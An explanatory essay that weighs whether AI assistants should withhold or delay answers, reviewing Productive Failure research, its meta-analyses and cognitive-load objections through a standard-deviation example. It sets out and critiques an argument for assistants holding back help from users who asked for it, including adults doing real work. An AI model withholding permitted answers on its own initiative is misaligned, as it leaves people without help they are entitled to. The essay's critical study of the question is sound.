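# Should AI assistants withhold answers? What Productive Failure research supports and where it stops

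## The argument for withholding answers, and the terms it uses

Productive Failure is a lesson design developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur. Students try to solve a new kind of problem, and usually fail, before anyone teaches them the idea that solves it. A teacher then builds the lesson on their attempts, comparing them with the standard solution. AI assistants such as ChatGPT can supply a standard solution within seconds, whether or not the person asking has tried the problem. Some researchers and teachers have concluded that assistants should withhold answers, at least for a while, so that people keep learning and don't become dependent on AI.

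Suppose two people ask an assistant the same question. Each has two rows of figures, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 2, 2, 8, 8, and wants to know which row is more consistent and how to measure consistency with a number. One is a fourteen-year-old whose class starts this topic tomorrow. Her figures are the goals two footballers scored. The other is a warehouse manager who has to choose between two suppliers today. His figures are how many days each took to deliver.

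The usual answer is the standard deviation, which measures how far the figures in a set typically lie from their average. Both rows average 5. Every figure in the first row lies 1 away from 5 and every figure in the second lies 3 away, so the standard deviations are 1 and 3, and the first row is more consistent. When the distances differ within a row, the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance. The manager can use this answer to pick the first supplier. But the girl might have got more out of tomorrow's lesson if she had spent half an hour inventing her own measure before seeing it. A reply that made her try first could help her, but it would mostly irritate the manager.

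The assistant can't tell from the wording which of them is asking, and knowing their ages would not quite settle whether to give the answer. If the girl had learned standard deviation last year and needed it only for a physics report, the calculation would be a chore. If the manager faced this choice every month, he might well want to learn. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026), a position paper on AI in education, considers what the help replaces. The same AI contribution can be marginal for an expert and indispensable for a learner who needs an accommodation, but for another learner it can replace the step that would have built the skill.

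### Five premises

The argument for withholding usually turns up in pieces. Brcic and Frljic (2026), in *The Effortless Trap*, hold that learning happens only when the student does the effortful part, and that an AI which does that part removes the work that builds the skill. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, draw on Productive Failure itself to ask when students should get access to a chatbot. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) raises a broader worry, that repeated and overly direct help may gradually shift reasoning from people to machines. Joined up and carried through to a rule for assistants in general, the reasoning needs five premises:

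1. People learn a new idea better if they struggle with a problem before anyone teaches them the idea.
2. Assistants that answer at once remove this struggle and leave people less able to do the work alone.
3. An assistant that holds its answers back prevents that loss.
4. All this applies to the people who actually use assistants, adults included.
5. The assistant, or the company that makes it, may impose the holding back on its users.

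Therefore assistants should withhold answers.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, and some could be true without the others. Premise 2 could be true even if premise 1 were false, because a person can get worse at something through lack of practice years after the lesson, whatever order it was taught in. Premise 3 doesn't follow from the first two. If the assistant refuses to answer and nobody else teaches the girl, she fails without getting the teaching that was supposed to make the failure productive. Premise 4 applies findings about students in a classroom to people who came to get something done. Premise 5 concerns permission, which no experiment can settle. The manager might benefit from a delay and still have every right to refuse it.

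The argument also needs all five at once. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and thought them independent, should give the whole set only about one chance in three. (That is not the chance that assistants should hold back, since some other argument might get there.)

The writers closest to this argument do not go as far as recommending a general rule of withholding answers. Brcic and Frljic would keep AI out of a student's first attempt at a new idea and out of the final test, allow guarded help in between, and let the student use AI for real work after showing competence without it. Trifonov and Levit accept direct explanation when a learner lacks the necessary background, when further struggle isn't helping, or when time is short or safety is at stake.

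### Overreliance, dependence and lost skill

The literature has separate terms for different kinds of reliance on AI. *Overreliance* is accepting AI output when one should not, especially when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as something a person does on a particular occasion, as distinct from a feeling of trust. One of their examples is a group of lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. Even people with relevant expertise can overrely. For example, a programmer can accept code with a security hole that he knows enough to spot. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "under-reliance" for the reverse mistake of rejecting good advice, and "appropriate reliance" for telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly.

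*Dependence* is needing AI help, or habitually seeking it, for tasks one could do or learn to do alone. Ibrahim and colleagues, who call it "overdependence", point out that dependence and overreliance can each occur without the other. A participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, described turning to chatbots "too quickly" despite knowing that it would probably be good to do the work themselves. That can happen even when the chatbot is right. The warehouse manager could be dependent without overrelying if they asked for a standard deviation every month for ten years and got the right number every time.

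*Deskilling* is losing a skill one had. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a physician who used to diagnose patients comes to spend the day validating AI recommendations, practises less, and gets worse at diagnosis. How much this matters depends on the skill. Ibrahim and colleagues allow that becoming slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators may be a small loss, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, partly because the models still make mistakes and partly because the skills at stake include writing, judgement and critical reasoning, on which much else depends. More accurate models weaken only the first of these reasons.

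Deskilling means losing a skill, so the term does not fit a trainee who has yet to develop one. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) uses "never-skilling" for capability that does not form, and separates it from "mis-skilling", in which a clinician absorbs the AI's errors into later reasoning. *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (BMJ, 2026) gives the example of a junior doctor for whom AI always drafts the first list of possible diagnoses, and likens this to learning to drive with the autopilot constantly on. Never-skilling is harder to notice than deskilling because the trainee has no earlier, better work to compare with.

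A fix for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. A tool that checked every citation against a database of cases would have kept the lawyers out of trouble without making them better at legal research. People using an assistant that never erred would no longer accept wrong answers from it, but they would have more reason to stop practising. For deskilling, *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, proposes reinstating the practice that AI displaced. That suits a physician who once had the skill, but a trainee who never had it needs teaching before practice will help her much. Either of them might still accept a bad recommendation on a busy night. A slower assistant might break someone's habit of asking, but it would not teach the manager to calculate a standard deviation.

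A study can show that a design reduces overreliance without showing that people learn more. For students of mathematical proof, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes whether they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice from whether they can later construct a proof unaided.

### Withholding, delaying and hinting

People also use "withhold" loosely. Strictly, *withholding* means never giving the answer, *delaying* means giving it after an attempt or a wait, and *hinting* means giving partial help in its place. An assistant that withholds would never tell the girl about the standard deviation, however long she tried. One that delays might ask for her own measure of consistency and then explain the usual one. One that hints might point out that both rows average 5 and ask how far each figure lies from that. The designs can overlap because the timing of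 help is separate from its form, as Rotter and colleagues rightly note. A tutor can give a hint now and the answer in ten minutes, or give hints and never the answer.

The distinction matters for premise 1 because Productive Failure is a form of delay. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, contrast it with instruction that "either provides or withholds information" and say its value comes from combining the two by delaying information. Kapur does train teachers to hold back. In an interview with Gysi, in *Productive Failure produces learning outcomes for the 21st century*, he describes the teacher's impulse to help anyone who does not know something, and reports that teachers can learn to resist it. But those teachers explain the concept later. Anyone who cites his work to support an assistant that never answers leaves out this later teaching.

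Hints seem to offer a middle way between giving an answer and withholding it. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) argues that good hints can support a learner's reasoning while leaving room for productive struggle. Much depends on the quality of the hint. Trifonov and Levit imagine two learners who finish the same correct proof, one who proposed and justified the key inference and another who found it in a leading question and wrote it down. A hint such as "Have you tried squaring each distance from the average?" similarly gives away most of the answer.

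*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) discusses an account of help-seeking by Aleven and colleagues, in which students may overuse answers when help is too easy to get, but give up the chance to correct a mistake when getting help takes too much effort. Education researchers call the wider problem of how much help to give and how much to hold back the assistance dilemma. Too much support can improve immediate performance but reduce what students retain. Difficulty is not valuable in itself, however. Bellwether's 2025 policy report, *productive struggle*, observes that AI that helps a student decode a text or organise first ideas may free up time for exploring and revising.

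### Telling learning from performance

Suppose the girl does twenty problems on standard deviation with an assistant beside her and gets every one right. She may still not have learned the topic. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) explain why in *Learning Versus Performance*. They use *performance* to mean what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it, which fluctuates. *Learning* is the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember something later and use it in new circumstances.

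Either can occur without the other. In one of their illustrations, a newcomer to a city learns the route to work by riding the bus every day, but her learning doesn't show until she has to drive. The girl may be in the opposite position, performing well without having learned the method. During practice the method is fresh in her mind, each problem resembles the last, and the assistant is there to choose the next step. We can't tell from her twenty correct answers how she would do without those supports. Her own impression isn't much help either, because Soderstrom and Bjork report that learners often take smooth practice as a sign of lasting learning. Brcic and Frljic call the result an "illusion of learning".

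A fair test therefore has to come later, without the AI, and preferably include some problems that differ from the practised ones. Even then, "less able" in premise 2 can mean less able than before or less able than the person would have been without the AI. Say the girl scores 50 on a test before a month of AI help and 50 after it, while similar classmates without AI go from 50 to 65. She has lost no ability but has missed 15 points' worth of learning. Trifonov and Levit insist on separating lost ability, forgone learning and assisted success without learning, because each calls for a different comparison. To show lost ability, or deskilling, a researcher has to know what people could do before they used the AI.

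The classmates may also have been keener on mathematics to begin with. If students choose how much AI to use, low exam scores among the heavy users may mean that AI held them back, or that struggling students use AI more often. *Random assignment* deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which treatment. If the groups are large enough, each gets a similar mix of keen and reluctant students, and of students who differ in ways nobody recorded. A later gap between the groups is then due to the treatment or to luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much luck could plausibly explain. Schools often cannot split a class, so many classroom studies compare whole existing classes. In these studies, called quasi-experiments, any prior difference between the classes gets mixed in with the effect of the teaching.

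Trifonov and Levit sketch a randomised test of delay in which each learner either attempts a key step before the AI discloses it or receives the step first and then explains it. Both groups would get the same final explanation and the same planned amount of support. After an interval, assessors would score all learners, including those who never finished, on a variant of the task without help that supplies the reasoning. Including those who never finished matters because, if the delay drove the weakest students to quit, dropping them from the count would make the delay look better than it was.

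One study marks out of 10 and another out of 100, so comparing such gaps requires a common scale. An *effect size*, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which is the quantity the girl and the manager were looking for. If one group averages 70, the other 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average member of the better group is then ahead of about 69% of the other group. A *d* of 0.2 would put that member ahead of about 58%, and a *d* of 0 ahead of half.

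The value of *d* also depends on how much students' scores vary. In a class of very similar students, with a standard deviation of 5, a five-point difference gives a *d* of 1, twice as large as before, though nobody has learned any more. The measure also leaves out teaching time, so two methods can have the same effect size even when one takes an extra hour.

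## How a Productive Failure lesson works

The idea that people learn a new concept better if they struggle first draws heavily on Kapur's studies of school physics and mathematics. *If At First You Don't Succeed*, a profile of Kapur from Teachers College, Columbia University, traces these studies to his doctoral dissertation there, on high-school students in India who solved problems together online. By 2006 he was using the name "Productive Failure" in a conference paper, and in 2008 he published a full experiment. Groups of three eleventh-graders from seven Indian schools worked on physics problems in an online chat, with each group randomly assigned either tidy textbook problems or messy ones. The groups with messy problems produced worse solutions. But when all the students then worked alone, first on tidy problems and then on messy ones, those whose groups had worked on messy problems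 did better on both.

*Designing for Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2012) attributes this to the delay in receiving structure. That structure came from the later, tidier problems in the 2008 experiment, and from a teacher in Kapur's subsequent classroom studies in Singapore.

In his 2025 book, also called *Productive Failure*, Kapur describes spending eight months on an equation as an engineering student. He tried many methods, including several that his supervisor suggested knowing they would fail. The supervisor then told him that a computer simulation would work, and he finished within a couple of months. Kapur believes the failed attempts taught him the problem, but nobody can know how he would have done if he had heard about the simulation in the first week.

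### The football lesson

In Kapur's 2012 study, 133 ninth-graders (aged 14 and 15) at a public school in Singapore learned about standard deviation a year earlier than usual. The school kept its existing classes together, so the study was a quasi-experiment. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) reports that the same teacher taught both versions of the lesson and that every class had four 50-minute periods.

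Both versions used a problem about a football club that wants to hire the most consistent scorer of three strikers. Students see how many goals each striker scored in each of twenty seasons. They have to come up with a formula for consistency that is fair to all three, and use it to choose one.

The Productive Failure classes began with this problem. In the *generation phase*, which lasted two periods, groups of three tried to invent a formula. (Kapur and Roll later gave the time as forty minutes.) The teacher encouraged them to keep going but didn't help with the mathematics. The *consolidation phase* came in the third period, when the teacher compared the groups' solutions with one another and then worked through the standard one. In the fourth period the students solved three practice problems, which the teacher discussed with them.

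In the instruction-first classes, the teacher spent the first period explaining standard deviation through two worked examples. After each example, the students solved a similar problem, such as comparing how much the rainfall varied in two months, and the class discussed their mistakes. They solved three more problems in the second period and the football problem in the third. In the fourth, they did the same three practice problems as everyone else. In total, they worked on nine problems, compared with four in the Productive Failure classes.

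The groups that had to invent a formula produced about six solutions each. No group found the standard deviation or, according to Kapur and Roll, any other formula that properly captured consistency. The instruction-first students, who already knew the standard deviation, used only that formula.

All the students took a test the next day. Some questions asked them to calculate and interpret a standard deviation. Others tested whether they understood why the formula looks as it does, for instance by asking whether it was better than a measure another student had invented. The transfer question required them to use standard deviation in a way they hadn't been taught. A physics student with a score of 94 and a chemistry student with 99 were competing for a science prize. Each had scored 9 more than the average top score in that subject over twelve years. But the top scores had a standard deviation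 of 3 in physics and about 6.3 in chemistry, so the 94 was more exceptional.

The Productive Failure classes did better on understanding and transfer, and no worse on calculation. In a similar experiment, reported in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011) compared two classes at a boys' school, with 74 students in all. On calculation, the Productive Failure class averaged 8.70 out of 10 and the other class 8.69. On judging flawed measures, the averages were 6.12 and 3.01, an effect size of about 1.4. That is very large for education research, but it comes from two test questions and two classes.

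Both experiments changed the lesson as well as the order of teaching. The Productive Failure classes got a lesson that analyzed their own solutions, and the other classes had no such solutions to discuss. The results therefore support the whole design, but they don't show how much students would have gained from the struggle if an ordinary lesson had followed it.

### What a wrong formula is good for

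Most students who see a column of numbers will try an average, but that doesn't distinguish the three strikers, who all average 14 goals a season. Subtracting the lowest season from the highest doesn't help either, since each man's worst season was 9 goals and his best was 19. Kapur and Roll explain that this was deliberate. Once students notice that the averages and ranges match, they have to look at how the seasons in between are spread.

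| | Arwen | Backhand | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals per season | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Worst and best season | 9 and 19 | 9 and 19 | 9 and 19 |
| Seasons with exactly 14 goals | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Total of year-to-year changes, ignoring direction | 84 | 54 | 91 |
| Standard deviation | 2.63 | 2.39 | 3.45 |

Kapur and Bielaczyc sorted the students' attempts into averages, graphs, counts and differences. A group that uses counts might count how often each player scored exactly his average. Backhand did so six times, Arwen four times and Right twice, so Backhand looks the most consistent. The standard deviation puts the three in the same order, so the group could easily think it had finished. But counting doesn't distinguish a season of 13 goals from a season of 9, because neither equals the average. It also gives the rows 4, 4, 6, 6 and 2, 2, 8, 8 the same score of zero, because neither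 contains its average of 5, although the second is more spread out. A teacher who puts those rows on the board can help the class see that a measure of consistency needs to include how far each figure lies from the average.

A group that works with differences might add up the changes in a player's score from one season to the next. If it keeps the minus signs, Arwen's changes add up to 0, because he scored 14 in both his first and last seasons. That would make him perfectly consistent, which is clearly wrong for a player whose scores include the run 14, 9, 14, 10, 15, 11. So the group drops the minus signs and gets totals of 84 for Arwen, 54 for Backhand and 91 for Right.

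This is better, but now Arwen looks almost as erratic as Right, while his standard deviation is much closer to Backhand's. This happens because Arwen tended to alternate between better and worse seasons. If the teacher rearranges each man's seasons from worst to best, the total falls to 10 for all three, even though their goal counts haven't changed. The formula therefore measures the order of the seasons as well as their spread. A manager who dislikes surprises might care about the order, and the formula would be a decent measure for that purpose. To remove the effect of order, the class has to measure every season from the same fixed point, and the average is the obvious candidate.

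After this, the teacher can present the standard solution as a series of fixes to the students' formulas. For Backhand, the teacher squares each season's distance from 14 so that seasons above and below average can't cancel out. The squares add up to 114. Dividing by 20 seasons gives 5.7, and taking the square root converts squared goals back to goals, giving 2.39. Kapur and Bielaczyc list ten "critical features" of the concept that comparing solutions can bring out. Most are phrased as questions, such as why we measure from a fixed point, why we use every season and not just the best and worst, and why we divide by the number of seasons. Students whose formulas went wrong at one of these points have a reason to care about the answer.

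### Four proposed mechanisms

Kapur and Bielaczyc argue that explaining a concept before students have tried a problem has two weaknesses. The students may not know enough to see what the parts of a formula are for, and they may not understand why anyone would put the parts together that way. Productive Failure is meant to address both weaknesses through four connected mechanisms.

Trying to solve the problem makes students *activate prior knowledge* about averages and graphs and find out what each can and can't do. Comparing the attempts helps them *notice critical features* such as the fixed point. They also have to *explain* those features to their group and to the class. For example, a student might work out that dividing by the number of seasons makes it fair to compare a veteran with a player who has had only eight. The teacher then helps the class *assemble* the features into the standard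 deviation.

The list of proposed mechanisms has varied. Kapur (2021), in *Using productive failure to activate deeper learning*, names activation, awareness, affect and assembly. Awareness means that students discover what they don't know, and affect includes their curiosity about the solution after they have worked on the problem. Mazziotti, Rummel and colleagues (2019), in *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure*, use three mechanisms, which include awareness of gaps but not affect. All the versions are plausible, and it is hard to choose between them partly because a good classroom result fits any of them.

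Kapur's main evidence for activation is that students who produced more solutions in the 2012 study scored higher on every part of the test. Kapur, Saba and Roll (2023), in *Prior math achievement and inventive production predict learning from productive failure*, found the same pattern among 105 eighth-graders at two schools. The groups averaged about five solutions to a problem on variance, none of them correct. The number of solutions predicted the students' scores a week after the unit, but their grades in a national mathematics exam did not. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that the method suits only strong students. But diligence could explain the link, since more diligent groups may both write down more ideas and listen better afterwards. Kapur and colleagues also acknowledge two studies by other researchers that found no link.

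Comparisons that remove one part of the design are more informative. Kapur and Bielaczyc had one class invent solutions while another studied and ranked solutions that earlier students had invented, which the researchers had rewritten as clear worked examples. The class that invented solutions averaged 4.77 out of 10 on judging flawed measures, compared with 3.44 for the other class, but the two differed little on calculation. In another comparison, a teacher told an instruction-first class about all ten critical features. The class that had invented solutions still showed better understanding, but it was no better at transfer. Inventing solutions therefore seems to add something beyond seeing good ones or hearing what matters about them. However, these comparisons again used one class for each method. Kapur and colleagues also cite later work by others in which students who observed other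 people's failures learned as much as those who failed themselves.

Kapur also tested whether hints would improve the generation phase. Of three seventh-grade classes taught by the same teacher, one received instruction first, one struggled without help, and one struggled with prompts and hints towards useful steps. The class without help did best, and the class with hints did not do reliably better than the one that had instruction first. Katharina Loibl and Nikol Rummel ran a similar comparison and found that hints led to better solutions but not to more learning. Kapur suggests that students may not be ready to use such guidance while still exploring, but he leaves open that other kinds of guidance could work.

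A teacher can apparently say quite a lot during the generation phase, provided that it isn't about the solution. Kapur and Rummel (2012), in *Productive failure in learning from generation and invention activities*, describe an experiment with physics undergraduates, some of whom got prompts to explore the data, explain their reasoning and check their methods. The prompts contained none of the mathematics that the students were trying to invent. The students who received them built more of the relevant features into their methods and revised those methods more often.

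### What the design requires

Besides being hard, the problem has to allow many approaches and let students make some progress without a flash of insight. The arithmetic should be light, so that they spend their time on ideas. Students also need some way to judge their own attempts, because nobody will do it for them during the generation phase. The football problem works well because most teenagers already have a feeling for what a consistent striker looks like. When a formula implies that Arwen is perfectly consistent, they know something is wrong without asking the teacher.

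Kapur and Roll estimate that writing such a problem takes two or three rounds. For a unit on average speed, Kapur and Bielaczyc used the story of Jasmine and Hady, who have to divide a journey between walking and cycling. The researchers ran pilot tests to see which methods seventh-graders would try, then chose the speeds so that one popular method, using ratios, would look promising but fail. They also wanted the problem to challenge students without frustrating them, and the right level of difficulty differs from school to school. At a school with weaker results, students in the pilot got frustrated sooner. The researchers dropped a set of individual problems there and used some of the time for an extra consolidation lesson.

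Students have to believe that failing is acceptable. In the Singapore schools, they were used to asking for help before they had really tried. Kapur and Bielaczyc asked the teachers to refuse help with the mathematics but to keep telling students that they didn't need to solve the problem as long as they tried different ways. Kapur and Roll recommend that teachers repeat this throughout the term and warn students that they may feel frustrated. They see this as changing the culture of a classroom more than changing a teaching method.

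Kapur and Roll report that the method is also effective when students work alone, so group work matters less than the early studies assumed. The teacher's role afterwards seems harder to leave out. In Kapur and Bielaczyc's lessons, the groups presented their solutions, and the teacher asked questions and rephrased the answers to bring out the critical features. They discussed when and why one solution works better than another, and the teacher avoided simply marking them right or wrong. Teachers who were used to lecturing needed training to do this. An assistant that made someone wait and then gave a stock explanation would leave out this discussion. According to Kapur and Roll, a 2021 meta-analysis found larger benefits where lessons followed the design more closely.

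### Where its designers would not use it

Kapur and Roll recommend using Productive Failure for only three to five key concepts a semester, such as ratios, chosen because a lot of later material depends on them. For procedures like calculating an average or manipulating algebraic expressions, they report that it is no more effective than direct instruction. A teacher who wants students to get quicker at long division therefore has little reason to spend two periods having them try and fail to invent the method.

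Most of the evidence for Productive Failure comes from science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The method has done less well for general skills that aren't tied to a subject, and there is little research on the humanities. It works better from secondary school onwards, possibly because older students are better at judging their own solutions. Mazziotti and colleagues tested it with 228 fifth-graders learning about equivalent fractions. Some children tried the problem before instruction and others after it, and both groups had a lesson that compared typical student solutions with the standard one. Those who tried the problem first learned no more than those who had instruction first.

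Kapur and Rummel do not think instruction should always come late, and they point out that none of the studies they introduce claims that failure is necessary for learning. Students can also succeed from the start and learn well, which Kapur and Rummel call "productive success". Students can also get the right answers without understanding them, or fail and learn nothing. Kapur expects this last result, "unproductive failure", to be the usual one if students explore a problem and no teaching follows.

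## How strong the evidence for struggling first is

Kapur's lessons in Singapore cover too few schools and topics to establish premise 1, that early struggle helps people learn a new idea. But other researchers have made the same comparison many times, and in 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur published a meta-analysis of the results in the *Review of Educational Research*. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

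A meta-analysis combined 166 group comparisons from 53 studies, found by June 2019, that cited any of five publications on Productive Failure and compared problem-solving first with instruction first. On understanding and transfer, the average effect was *g* = 0.36 in favour of problem-solving first. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of averages that fit the data, ran from 0.20 to 0.51. On carrying out procedures, the average was −0.03, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.15, so the order made no detectable difference.

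If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 puts the average student who struggled first ahead of about 64% of the students who had instruction first. That is a decent gain from swapping two parts of a lesson. The meta-analysis classes the effect as large, using a benchmark that sets the threshold for educational interventions at 0.20. But that benchmark comes from trials that used standardised tests, while many studies of Productive Failure use a short test that the researchers wrote for the topic. Tests that closely match the lesson tend to show bigger differences than general exams.

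The meta-analysis doesn't support an even larger claim that Kapur made in an interview with Edutopia, a website for teachers. He said the average effect of Productive Failure was twice what a student learns in a year from a good teacher. Both groups in each comparison received instruction, and the interventions lasted only hours or days. A gain of 0.36 standard deviations applies only to the topic the student was taught.

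The average also combines very different results. Children in grades 2 to 5 (roughly ages 7 to 11) did slightly better with instruction first, with an average effect of −0.09. Students learning general skills, such as how to set up a fair experiment by changing one thing at a time, also did slightly better with instruction first. Where lessons followed the Productive Failure design more closely, the average effects favored struggling first and ranged from 0.37 to 0.58.

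Nearly three quarters of the comparisons concerned mathematics or physics, and many of those dealt with a handful of topics such as variance, so a good part of the evidence about learning "new concepts" is about learning to measure spread. The search was also biased, because it would have missed researchers who compared the two orders for some other purpose and had no reason to cite Kapur. *Learning from failure*, an earlier meta-analysis by Darabi, Arrington and Sayilir (2018), searched five databases and found 62 relevant publications, but only 12 were experiments with usable statistics. Its average effect was similar, at 0.43.

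### Close adherence and loose controls

Of the 166 comparisons, 81 used random assignment and changed only the order of the two phases. The other 85 were quasi-experiments, in which classes could also differ in their teachers, the help they received, or how the material was delivered.

The meta-analysis scored each problem-solving-first lesson on seven features of the Productive Failure design, such as whether students worked in groups and whether the teaching built on their solutions. Lessons in the quasi-experiments had on average 77% of the features, compared with 32% in the randomised comparisons.

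This makes it hard to tell what produces the bigger effects. Across all the comparisons, each extra percentage point of adherence went with an increase of 0.0065 in the effect size. At that rate, the gap between 32% and 77% adherence corresponds to a difference of about 0.29, which is most of the overall average. The full design may simply teach better, or studies with looser controls may have let in other advantages, such as a more enthusiastic teacher in the Productive Failure class.

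Sinha and Kapur favour the first explanation. They argue that a strict experiment has to water down one or both lessons to keep them comparable, and may end up comparing two poor lessons. They also found no sign that adherence predicted results differently in the two kinds of study, but this is only mildly reassuring, since so few of the randomised lessons can have come close to the full design. Adherence is also hard to separate from length, because interventions that lasted more than a day averaged 74% adherence, compared with 42% for those that fitted into one day.

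The 81 randomised comparisons had a lower average effect than the quasi-experiments, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. So loose controls probably don't account for the whole benefit. It is less certain that a teacher who adds the remaining features will get a much larger benefit.

### Where the figure of 0.87 comes from

The meta-analysis also estimates the true effect at 0.87 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. This correction normally lowers the average effect, but here it more than doubles it, which needs an explanation.

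The estimate comes from a method called p-curve, which uses only statistically significant results, meaning those with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment did nothing. If a treatment does nothing, the significant p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If it works, they bunch near 0, and researchers can estimate the size of the effect from how tightly they bunch.

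Suppose that struggling first has an effect of 0.8 in half of all classrooms and no effect in the other half. The average effect is 0.4, but nearly all the significant results will come from the classrooms where it works, so p-curve will give an estimate close to 0.8. That estimate is reasonable for those classrooms but poor for a teacher who doesn't know which half she is in. The meta-analysis found that the effect does vary with age and with what students are learning.

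Statisticians disagree about how far to trust p-curve. In a paper for the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Richard Morey and Clintin Davis-Stober argue, among other criticisms, that it gives biased estimates when studies differ in power, which is a study's chance of detecting a real effect. Uri Simonsohn, who helped to invent the method, responds in *P-curve works in practice* (2025). He accepts that the bias can occur but attributes it to unusual sets of studies, in which some were almost certain to get a significant result. In a more ordinary simulation, with wide variation between studies, the estimate was off by about 1%.

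Simonsohn may well be right, but his simulations test whether p-curve can describe the studies that came out significant, so 0.87 is still not an average for all 166 comparisons. P-curve is good for testing whether selective publication alone could explain a set of significant results, and here it apparently could not. That is good evidence that struggling first has a real effect in some classrooms, but 0.36 is the better guide to the typical size of the effect.

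### The cognitive load objection

Some psychologists would expect the opposite result. Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller and others developed, starts from the limits of working memory, the part of memory that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Working memory can handle perhaps four new items at once. Long-term memory has no known limit, and a person can draw on it without much strain.

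*Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* (Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2019) illustrates the theory with animals in a forest. A pupil can learn their names one at a time, because no name depends on another. But to work out what happens to the hawks when the slugs decline, she must keep in mind that thrushes eat slugs and hawks eat thrushes. Cognitive load theorists call this *element interactivity*, meaning the number of things a learner must hold in mind together because they depend on one another. It falls as she learns, because once she knows the food chain well, she can treat it as a single item.

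On this account, asking a beginner to find her own method is a mistake. The search fills her working memory, leaving little capacity to notice anything useful or take in the lesson afterwards. She would do better with a *worked example*, a problem shown with every step of its solution. As she becomes more expert, worked examples help her less and can eventually get in her way, because she has to reconcile them with what she already knows.

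The simplest way to test whether the order matters is to give some learners an example followed by a problem, and others the same problem followed by the same example. Ashman and colleagues cite three studies that did this, and in all three the learners who saw the example first did better. But a printed example is a poor substitute for a teacher who goes through the class's failed attempts, so these studies are better evidence about struggling first in general than about Productive Failure.

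Their own experiments were more like a lesson. The first involved 64 pupils in Year 5, about ten years old, at a school in Victoria, Australia. The pupils had to decide which of several light bulbs was the most "energy saving". In one problem, bulb A used 30 joules of electrical energy a second and gave out 15 as light, bulb B used 20 and gave out 12, and bulb C used 30 and gave out 12. The right answer is B, which turns 60% of its energy into light, compared with 50% for A and 40% for C. Many children pick A because it gives the most light.

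Half the pupils worked on such problems for 15 minutes while the others read about an unrelated topic. Everyone then had the same 25-minute lesson, which covered the usual wrong answer and why it is wrong, and then the groups swapped tasks. Six days later, on questions like the ones they had practised, the pupils who had the lesson first averaged 24.7 out of 35 and the others 17.6, a *d* of 0.56. The lesson-first group also averaged more on transfer questions, some of them about electric fans, by 11.4 to 8.3 out of 28, but that difference just missed statistical significance.

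In the second experiment, with 71 different pupils, Ashman and colleagues gave the heat from each bulb instead of the light, so the pupils had to subtract to find the light before they could calculate anything else. By the researchers' count, this raised the number of interacting elements from eight to twelve. The lesson-first group now did significantly better on both kinds of question, with effect sizes of 0.57 and 0.56.

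These careful experiments count against the view that struggling first always helps, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind them. Adding four elements hardly changed the effect on similar questions (0.56, then 0.57), and chance could easily produce the rise on transfer, from 0.47 to 0.56, in groups of this size. Neither experiment included easy material, on which problem-solving first could work better under the theory. A child with a calculator also may not need to hold eight things in mind at once, since she can deal with one bulb, write down the answer and go on to the next.

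Practice after the lesson could explain at least part of the result. The lesson-first pupils spent 15 minutes practising the method after learning it. The others did the same calculations as the teacher during the lesson, then read about deep-sea organisms. In Kapur's football lesson, by contrast, every class solved practice problems after the teaching. The Australian tests also gave marks for correct calculations and choices, with no questions about why the method works, and the pupils were in the age group for which the meta-analysis found no benefit. A defender of Productive Failure could therefore accept all the paper's results and give up only the claim that the method suits everyone.

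### Whether poor adherence explains the failures

Kapur's side has a general answer to unfavourable results, which is that the lessons weren't really Productive Failure. In *When Productive Failure Fails*, Sinha and Kapur (2019) checked which design features were used in each of 60 comparisons between struggling first and instruction first.

| Result for problem-solving first | Comparisons | Students worked in groups | Teaching built on students' solutions |
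|---|---|---|---|
| Better than instruction first | 36 | 69% | 64% |
| No significant difference | 17 | 53% | 35% |
| Worse than instruction first | 7 | 0% | 0% |

The pattern is striking, but it is partly fair to reply that these experiments left out part of the method. If the benefit comes from a teacher showing students what was wrong with their own formulas, an experiment without that step can't show that the full method doesn't work.

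But 13 of the 36 successes also lacked teaching that built on students' solutions, and 11 lacked group work. If a loose version counts as support when it succeeds and as poor adherence when it fails, its failures can never count against the method. Sinha and Kapur offer many other reasons for disappointing results. Some students care more about looking able than about learning, some lessons include no practice afterwards, and in one study the labels on a graph may have tied students too closely to a particular context. Each is plausible, but with so many to choose from after the event, researchers could find one to fit almost any failure.

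Cognitive load theorists can also explain away results that seem to contradict their theory. Ashman and colleagues suggest that problem-solving first may have worked better in other studies because the material had few interacting elements. They add that questions about concepts probably have fewer than questions about procedures, which would account for much of Kapur's evidence. Chen and Kalyuga (2019), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, likewise use element interactivity, the type of knowledge and the learner's expertise to explain why studies disagree. Unless researchers count the interacting elements before they see the results, this theory is as hard to refute as the other one.

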